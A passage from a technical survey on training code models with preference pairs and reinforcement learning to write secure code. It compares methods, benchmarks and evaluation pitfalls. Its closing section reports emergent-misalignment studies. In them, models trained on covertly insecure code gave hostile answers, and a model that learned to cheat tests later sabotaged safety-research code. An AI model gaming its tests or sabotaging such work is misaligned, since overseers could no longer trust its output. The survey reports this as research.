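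Ordinary SimPO has a weakness on such pairs because it divides each response's log-probability by that response's length. Suppose the two programs begin with the same 30 tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −6. If the chosen program has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the shared tokens contribute −0.12 to the chosen program's average and −0.15 to the rejected program's. With $\beta = 10$, this difference gives the chosen program a lead of 0.3 unrelated to security. If the shared tokens' total falls to −12, the lead doubles to 0.6. SimPO can therefore reduce its loss by making shared code less likely whenever the secure version is longer, as it usually is in the DiSCo data. LPO leaves the shared tokens out of the comparison and uses SFT to make them more likely.

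LPO can still push too hard on small edits. Take two 40-token functions that differ only in whether a download call contains `verify=True` or `verify=False`. The LPO experiments used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 5.4$, so reaching the target requires

$$\frac{10}{40}\big(\log P(\texttt{True}) - \log P(\texttt{False})\big) = 5.4$$

The log-probabilities must differ by 21.6, so `False` must have a probability below about one in two billion. The preference loss therefore keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned the fix. Dividing by the number of marked tokens instead of the full length would make the target easier to reach.

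The results for StarCoder2-7B show how much each part of the method contributes. A SecurityEval program counts as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit found at least one issue in it, and pass@1 is measured on the Python problems in HumanEval-X.

| Training | Insecure programs | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the SFT term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
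| LPO without the explanation | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| LPO without SFT beforehand | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Removing the SFT term gave the lowest share of insecure programs, but the model solved about 19 fewer of the 164 problems. ProSec showed a similar trade-off when it used few ordinary-task pairs. Removing the explanation lowered pass@1 even more. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* suggests that writing the explanation keeps training from focusing too much on security. Another possible reason is that the explanation supplies much of the text for the SFT term, so removing it also weakens that term.

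The other models had mixed results. MBXP is a second set of programming problems.

| Model | Insecure, SFT | Insecure, LPO | HumanEval-X, SFT | HumanEval-X, LPO | MBXP, SFT | MBXP, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 29.3% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
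| StarCoder2-7B | 31.6% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.9% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

Mistral lost 8.4 points of pass@1 on HumanEval-X, or about 14 problems, and all four models did worse on MBXP than after SFT alone. They still did better than before any training, which is the comparison that *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* emphasises. But a developer who has already done SFT needs the comparison with SFT alone, and on these figures the extra step makes the models somewhat worse at writing working code, even with the SFT term in place.

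The security gains may also be somewhat inflated, because CodeQL and Bandit guided the repair of the training data and were also used to test the trained models. All the methods in the table share that advantage, but a method that optimizes more strongly for the training labels could gain more from it.

SimPO hardly changed the SFT results in the LPO experiments, but this may not hold elsewhere. Xu and colleagues obtained large security gains from SimPO on the ProSec pairs after searching extensively for good settings. The poor result in the LPO experiments could be due to the data or the settings as much as to the loss.

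### DPO compared with BoNBoN

BoNBoN also combines SFT with a preference loss, to give a model the benefit of best-of-N sampling without generating N responses for every request. The SFT term trains the model to reproduce the best response from a set of samples, and the preference loss compares that response with the worst one.

Sivapiran and Uddin compared BoNBoN with DPO on five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. They built separate datasets for functional goals, such as correctness, and non-functional ones, such as readability. Each dataset had roughly 31,000 to 73,000 pairs, generated by the model being trained. All models first received SFT on the chosen responses.

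For the functional pairs, Sivapiran and Uddin randomly chose one program that passed the tests and one that failed. BoNBoN's "best" and "worst" therefore meant only pass and fail, which may have put it at a disadvantage. For the non-functional pairs, they changed the prompts to target each quality but describe no other rule for rejecting a response, so it is unclear how well these pairs separate readable code from unreadable code.

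The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions. The quality score is the average rating out of 10 from GPT-3.5, whose reliability as a judge was doubtful even in the researchers' own validation.

| Model | HumanEval before | DPO | BoNBoN | Quality before | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
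| CodeLlama-7B | 39.0% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 72.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

DPO matched or beat BoNBoN on HumanEval for every model, but it improved on the starting point only for DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which solved about two more problems. Only Llama-3's quality rating rose by more than a few hundredths of a point. Because the two goals had separate datasets, the table can't show whether Llama-3's better rating came with more broken code.

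The pretrained versions had much larger percentage gains, but they started from very low quality ratings. CodeLlama's rating rose by 75% with BoNBoN, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Pretrained Llama-3 averaged 0.03, so the judge must have given it zero almost every time. Gains at this level probably reflect a model that is starting to answer requests at all, and are weak evidence of better readability. Pretrained Llama-3 did improve in correctness, from 37.2% to 53.0% with DPO, but that is still below the 61.0% that the instruction-tuned version scored before any preference training.

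Sivapiran and Uddin recommend starting with non-functional goals because these improved more reliably. In their results, however, the instruction-tuned models improved in 53% of non-functional cases and 51% of functional ones. They also suggest DPO for Llama models and BoNBoN for DeepSeek models, but the study included only one Llama model and two DeepSeek models, so this is at most a reason to try both methods.

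Their most practical advice is to test the model after SFT and consider stopping if it has got worse, because only a quarter of such models recovered fully. Llama-3's HumanEval score fell from 61.0% to 57.9% during SFT, and neither method restored it. Llama-3's quality rating was an exception, falling from 5.42 to 5.15 during SFT before DPO raised it to 6.53.

### Training a reward model on several criteria

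A developer can also use the pairs to train a reward model. The Themis reward models by Paul and colleagues range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their loss adds two terms to the standard one for reward models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \lambda\log p(y_w \mid x, c) + \mu\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses for request $x$ and criterion $c$. The term with $\lambda$ is SFT again. It trains the reward model to generate the chosen response as well as score it, which helps preserve its knowledge of code.

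The term with $\mu$ limits the size of the scores by keeping the two scores in each pair centred on zero. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same ranking probability as scores of 1 and −1, because both pairs differ by 2, but the term penalises the first pair more because its squared sum is 64 rather than 0.

In the published formula, the last term has the opposite sign from the one shown here. With that sign, adding 100 to both scores would reduce the loss without changing the ranking, and nothing would stop the scores from growing. But Paul and colleagues say the term is meant to restrain the scores, and they report that larger values of $\mu$ restrained them too much. Both statements fit only the sign shown here, so the published one is almost certainly a misprint.

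The two extra terms seem worthwhile. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.2%. It fell to 85.1% when Paul and colleagues also left out an earlier training stage on about 110,000 general preference pairs.

The next table compares Themis with some of the strongest earlier reward models, by the percentage of pairs in the Themis benchmark that each ranked correctly.

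| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Athene, 70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

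At 8 billion parameters, Themis is about 4 points ahead of the earlier models on correctness, 11 on readability and 18 on security. Even the smallest Themis model beats Athene, which is more than a hundred times its size, on everything except correctness.

This comparison favours Themis because many of the test pairs were mined the same way as its training pairs. According to the published counts, mined commits supply about 91% of the readability test and 78% of the security test, but only 17% of the correctness test. Themis's lead is smallest on correctness, as one would expect if training on pairs mined the same way raises its scores.

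The sources overlap for speed as well, since both sets include contest solutions from the CodeNet collection. The separate repositories and dates rule out simple memorisation of the commits, but a reward model can still learn what a typical mined improvement looks like. A security test from another source would better show how much of the 18-point lead holds on other data.

Training on all the criteria together worked better than specialising. A model trained only on readability pairs reached 71.1% on readability, compared with 86.1% for the model trained on all criteria. One trained only on correctness pairs reached 62.3% on readability and 75.6% on security. Part of the difference arises because the specialised models had fewer pairs to train on. The results still suggest that adding pairs for other criteria would help a builder with a small readability dataset.

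A reward model also has to score deceptive code correctly, because reinforcement learning will find any trick that raises the score. Paul and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct and incorrect Python programs that had been altered to mislead a judge. The 32-billion-parameter Themis model ranked 83.0% of the pairs correctly. At 8 billion parameters, Themis reached 74.5% and CodeScaler 75.4%, so training on several criteria gave no advantage on this test. The test covers only correctness, and Paul and colleagues didn't use the scores to train a code model, so it is still unknown whether Themis leads to more secure or readable programs.

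### Reinforcement learning with a vulnerability reward model

SecCoderX, the method from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trains a code model with such scores rather than stored pairs. The code model answers the 24,000 security-related requests described earlier, a reward model checks each answer for a flaw, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The code model then writes new answers, so the feedback is always about its current mistakes.

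The reward model is based on Qwen3-8B. It first learned from GPT-4.1's explanations of what a piece of code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each is present. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right verdict. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, averaged 67.9 across four datasets. Qwen3-8B scored 57.7 without this training, and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3.

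Each request comes with the CWE number of the weakness it is meant to provoke. The reward model checks for that weakness, which is easier than searching for any possible flaw. However, a program that avoids SQL injection but stores a password in plain text might still earn the full security reward.

The reward has parts for security, length and structure. A program earns 2 points for security if the reward model detects no flaw and 0 otherwise. It earns 1 point for length if it has at most 30% fewer or 50% more lines than the original model's answer. A program that is between 30% and 50% shorter loses half a point, and one that is more than 50% shorter or longer loses 2 points. The table shows the combined security and length points for an original answer of 20 lines, assuming equal weights.

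| New program | Security | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 lines, no flaw found | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 lines, no flaw found | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 lines, flaw found | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 32 lines, no flaw found | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With the length part, an empty program earns nothing, but a program that avoids the flaw by dropping 40% of the code still scores higher than the complete, flawed one. The structure part should reduce this problem because it compares the two programs' syntax trees, so a program that drops a large part of the task loses similarity. The 32-line program shows the opposite problem, where a legitimate fix that needs a lot of extra code scores no better than an empty file.

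None of these parts runs the program. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* explains that writing tests for so many varied requests would cost too much. Staying close to the original answer keeps the code working only if that answer worked. If it had a bug, similarity rewards the model for keeping it.

### Comparing SecCoderX with stored pairs

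The SecCoderX paper reports results as an Effective Safety Rate, which combines security with whether the code works. It reports that SecCoderX raised this rate by about 10% over the original models, while earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%. Xu and colleagues, however, found that utility rose slightly after training on ProSec. The two results are compatible because ProSec's utility tests used ordinary programming problems, and a model can keep solving those but still write code that doesn't work when a request involves security.

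The reported gains don't show that reinforcement learning is better than preference pairs, because the approaches differ in several other ways.

| | SecCoderX | ProSec |
|---|---|---|
| When the model's answers are labelled | throughout training | once, before training |
| Labeller | a trained reward model | a static analyser |
| Protection for working code | similarity to the original answer | ordinary-task pairs |
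| Checking labels by hand | only on samples of a changing set | possible before training starts |

The earlier evidence on on-policy pairs for coding suggests that fresh answers help, but a reward model's errors are more dangerous when training continues against it. If the reward model fails to detect one disguised form of command injection, a stored dataset contains only the examples that the code model happened to write. During reinforcement learning, however, the code model receives full reward each time it writes that form and can learn to write it more often.

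The reward model makes many such errors. It catches about 81% of flaws, but about 41% of its warnings are wrong. If half of the test programs were vulnerable, these figures would mean that it wrongly flagged more than half of the safe ones.

Stored pairs also allow slower, more reliable labelling. A one-minute exploit test is practical when it runs once per pair, but far less so when every training step produces a new batch of answers to test.

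A fair test would start reinforcement learning and training on stored pairs from the same code model and the same 24,000 requests. Both methods would generate the same total number of answers. To make the stored pairs, the SecCoderX reward model would label several answers to each request once, and the code model would then train on the pairs using a preference loss with an SFT term. If reinforcement learning still did better, the likely reason would be its use of fresh answers. A third version could generate new pairs after each round of DPO to show how much of the benefit is available without reinforcement learning.

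## Testing whether the trained model writes better code

The quickest way to test a model trained on security pairs is to run the analyser that labelled the pairs on the model's new code. This measures how well the model has learned the labels, but it may overstate how safe the code is. Suppose the analyser flags database queries built with `+` but misses those built with f-strings. A model that switches from `+` to f-strings gets a better score, although an attacker can inject SQL just as easily. The test also can't detect the other ways of satisfying the analyser described earlier, because it uses the same analyser.

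### When the labeller is also the tester

Several of the best-known results have this weakness.

| Dataset or method | What decided the training labels | What tested the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | CodeQL | CodeQL |
| ProSec | PurpleLlama's analyser | the same analyser |
| DiSCo | GPT-4o, with repairs guided by CodeQL and Bandit | CodeQL and Bandit |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
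| SecCoderX | a trained reward model | PurpleLlama's analyser and CWEval's tests |

The overlap is most direct in ProSec, where Xu and colleagues assume that a program without warnings is secure, both when they select repairs for training and when they score the trained model. For DiSCo, *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counts every issue CodeQL or Bandit finds in a test program, while many earlier tests looked only for the weakness the request was meant to provoke. But it calculates the insecure share from valid programs only, so this measure doesn't penalise a model for code that doesn't parse.

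The earlier CodeUltraFeedback results suggest how much a shared labeller can matter. Adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's ratings a lot but barely changed GPT-4's.

For security, the best evidence is in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, which tested ProSec and SafeCoder alongside its own method, SecCoderX. It used CyberSecEval (the part of PurpleLlama that relies on an analyser) and CWEval (which runs the programs). These are the results for two of the three models, in percent.

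| Model | Training | Safe, CyberSecEval | Safe, CWEval | Functional tests passed, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | none | 64.5 | 23.5 | 42.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | ProSec | 77.0 | 16.0 | 27.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 79.1 | 21.0 | 35.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | SecCoderX | 73.6 | 24.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 61.5 | 33.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | ProSec | 69.3 | 27.4 | 48.6 |
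| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SafeCoder | 67.9 | 19.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCoderX | 69.4 | 38.7 | 56.1 |

Training with either ProSec or SafeCoder improved all three models' security scores on the analyser but lowered them on CWEval. The shared labeller is probably only part of the reason. A program that crashes is likely to fail CWEval's security tests as well as its functional ones, so some of the drop in safety may be a loss of function. The two benchmarks also use different tasks. The researchers who ran this comparison were testing rival methods, and they had trained one of the ProSec models themselves.

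### Counting programs that both work and resist attack

A joint measure avoids much of this confusion. Let $f_i$ be 1 if response $i$ passes all its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be 1 if it resists all its security tests. Over $N$ responses, the joint share is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i$$

A response counts only if it does both. In this invented example, a model answers 100 requests before and after security training.

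| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 45 | 38 |
| Works but is insecure | 25 | 12 |
| Broken, with no flaw found | 15 | 42 |
| Broken and insecure | 15 | 8 |
| Security score | 60% | 80% |
| Working programs | 70% | 50% |
| Joint share | 45% | 38% |

The security score rises by 20 points, but there are seven fewer usable programs. Most of the apparent improvement comes from broken programs, in which the security tests find no vulnerabilities.

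Publishing the two scores separately doesn't solve the problem. If $F$ is the share of working programs and $S$ the share of secure ones, all one can conclude is that

$$\max(0,\,F+S-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(F,S)$$

Before training, the joint share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and afterwards anywhere from 30% to 50%, so nobody can tell from the separate scores whether it rose or fell. For ProSec, even these limits can't be calculated, because Xu and colleagues measured utility and security on different requests.

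Results on BaxBench resemble the invented example. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested Steering, which interrupts the model when Semgrep raises a warning and adds the warning to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the joint share fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Another method, which has the model repair its code until Bandit reports nothing, reduced the exploitable share for Qwen2.5-72B from 33.3% to zero, but none of the repaired applications worked.

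Leaving out the broken programs and reporting only the share of working ones that are secure also hides the loss. In the invented example, that share rises from 64% to 76%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) contains real cases. It compares a model with and without a system that supplies security requirements, in three runs of 28 BaxBench applications each.

| Run | Working | Secure share of working | Working and secure |
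|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call, FastAPI | 26 → 21 | 65% → 86% | 17 → 18 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 → 18 | 70% → 83% | 16 → 15 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 → 19 | 75% → 84% | 18 → 16 |

The percentage of working applications that were secure rose in every run, but the number that were both working and secure hardly changed. The percentage can rise because the applications that are hardest to secure stop working and are no longer counted.

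SecCoderX's Effective Safety Rate is a more lenient version of the joint share. It gives a secure program credit for the share of functional tests it passes, so passing eight out of ten counts as 0.8 of a success. Partial credit helps when few programs pass every test, although a program that fails two tests may be useless. On CWEval alone, SecCoderX raised the rate modestly, from 30.4% to 34.3% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 32.9% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter one, and lowered it from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama. Most of the roughly 10% average improvement therefore came from CyberSecEval, which used an analyser to check safety and a model judge to rate how well the code worked.

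The difference between separate and joint scores can be very large, as it was for SafeCoder and SVEN earlier. Across the methods tested in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, analyser scores ranged from 64.8% to 98.5%, but 37% to 60% of the output didn't work and only 3.0% to 13.3% passed every check. The strict standard explains part of that gap, since a false alarm from a single analyser fails a good program.

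### Benchmarks with both kinds of test

CWEval's tasks are small, and each comes with functional and security tests. BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real work because the model has to write the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 frameworks in six languages. For each kind of application, security experts wrote automated attacks. Some send malicious requests, such as SQL injection or path traversal. Others look for passwords or unencrypted secrets in the files the application produces.

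The best model in the original tests wrote a correct and secure application for 38% of the tasks, and about half of all correct applications were insecure. More recent results are only somewhat better. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached 38.9% on the 84 Python tasks that need only one file, and the unaided model in the three runs of 28 applications reached 57% to 64%. These tests used different parts of BaxBench, so we can't use them to rank the models.

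BaxBench also has three versions of each prompt. One doesn't mention security, another gives a general security reminder, and the last names the weaknesses that the attacks will target. A model trained to write secure code should be tested on the version without a reminder, because most users won't give one. The version that names the weaknesses is meant to show the best a model could do. It raised the number of working and secure applications in two of the three runs, from 17 to 23 and from 16 to 20, but lowered it from 18 to 15 in the other, so it isn't a reliable upper limit.

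*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that the security gains from its prompting method, BRACE, generally carried over to BaxBench's running applications, with a modest loss of functionality. This is an encouraging sign that security improvements on short programs can be real.

### Whole repositories and agents

Professional programmers mostly add to existing projects, and many now leave part of that work to agents that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark for agents working in real projects, and found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code the agents wrote.

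Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes and tracks newer agents. It has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects, covering 77 CWEs. The security score is the share of tasks for which the agent's solution passes both the functional and the security tests. The table gives six of the 21 results, which date from March to May 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

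| Agent | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Cursor | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.3% | 17.9% | 23% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |

Two of these combinations solve the same share of tasks, yet one produces more than twice as many secure solutions as the other. GPT-5.5 solves far more tasks with the Cursor agent than with Codex, but its joint share is nearly the same in both. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires using the same agent both times.

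Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores. The tasks are built around known types of weakness, so ordinary requests would probably lead to fewer flaws. Still, the results agree with those in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, and the gap between working code and secure code is too large for either point to explain.

There is much less evidence on whether preference training helps when a model adds code to an existing repository. The main tests of ProSec, DiSCo and SecCoderX all used single, self-contained programs. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* acknowledges that its security benchmarks are small and easy, and recommends testing on tasks from whole repositories. In a repository, new code may be flawed because of something it leaves out. For example, every other function in the project might call `check_permission` before returning a customer's data, while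 the new one doesn't. Learning to use query parameters doesn't teach a model to include that call.

A method can help on one benchmark and do harm on another. Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's joint share from 52.5% to 64.4% on RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks, but lowered it by ten points on BaxBench. Good results on short functions are therefore a reason to try a method on a repository, but only weak evidence that it will work there.

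Readability can also suffer as a project grows. Snorkel AI hosts a benchmark in which agents extend the same code through a series of checkpoints, 196 in all. By its strictest count, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the checkpoints and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.3%, a difference of four checkpoints. But Astra's code was much less verbose, scoring 0.158 for verbosity to Sol's 0.376. Astra's code was more bloated at medium effort, where its score for erosion, a measure of code bloat, was 0.701, compared with 0.559 at the highest setting shown.

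### A test plan

A useful comparison includes at least three models: the original, one given only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the one trained on the pairs. All three should receive the same requests and settings.

1. **Measure the joint share on new requests.** None of them should resemble a training request. Use attacks where possible, and report the working share and the secure share as well, so that readers can see which one moved.

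2. **Hold out some weaknesses.** Remove whole families of related CWEs from the training data and test on them. Removing only individual CWEs, as in the DiSCo experiment described earlier, can leave close relatives in the training data.

3. **Hold out a language.** DiSCo covers only Python, so its results don't show what would happen in C, where many serious flaws involve memory that Python manages automatically. A dataset that covers five languages could leave one out of training and use it only for testing.

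4. **Add an analyser that had no part in the labelling.** It should have different rules. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common patterns, such as `eval` and commands run through a shell, so when both report fewer problems, that is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* adds a benchmark that uses SonarQube as well as CodeQL for this reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* found that no single scanner covers every kind of issue.

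5. **Have programmers judge readability without knowing which model wrote what.** Show them working answers to the same request from the old and new models, in random order. If they have no real preference, they will pick the new model's version between 40 and 60 times out of 100 in about 96% of such tests. For maintainability, they can make the same small change to each program while someone records how long it takes.

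6. **Run the full coding standard.** The training pairs may cover only twenty rules, and a model can improve on those while breaking others more often. Ignore comments that suppress warnings, report mandatory rules separately, and have a person check a sample for the rules that no tool can decide.

7. **Test general coding ability before and after.** Include pass@10, the expected share of problems for which at least one of ten responses works. In the SecCoderX comparison, training CodeLlama on ProSec left its pass@1 on HumanEval+ unchanged at 26.0%, but its pass@10 fell from 57.3% to 34.8%. The model had probably become less varied, so asking it to try again helped less.

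The two models should be compared task by task. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the new model succeeds on 14 that the old one failed and fails on 6 that the old one solved, so the joint share rises by eight points. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* uses this kind of calculation, called McNemar's test. It also runs each model that it reaches over the internet three times, because these models' answers vary even at the setting that should make them repeatable.

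### Misbehaviour outside code

Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw.

The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. Surprisingly, it also gave harmful answers to open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, a model judge rated about 20% of its answers as harmful or hostile to people. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

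A model fine-tuned on secure answers showed no such change. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So insecure code alone doesn't seem to cause the change. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to act like someone who would secretly give a user dangerous code.

Later experiments found the same effect with other data and training methods. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and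 largely reversed it with a few hundred harmless examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model in programming environments where it learned to cheat the tests. The model later tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials.

Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs. No published experiment appears to have shown that security pairs with reversed labels have the same effect. They plausibly could, since reinforcement learning can cause it too, and a fully reversed dataset would train a model to prefer insecure code that nobody asked for. Ordinary label noise is a much weaker influence. By the earlier estimates, an analyser reverses perhaps 5% to 14% of randomly matched pairs, whereas all 6,000 answers in the original experiment were insecure.

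A complete reversal could still happen by accident, if someone swaps the columns for chosen and rejected responses, or on purpose. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that others could use DiSCo's insecure programs to train a model to write insecure code, though it doesn't test this. Checking a few dozen pairs by hand before training would catch swapped columns. After training, the developer can ask the old and new models open questions like those in the original experiment. If 1% of the new model's answers were harmful, a sample of 300 would contain at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time.
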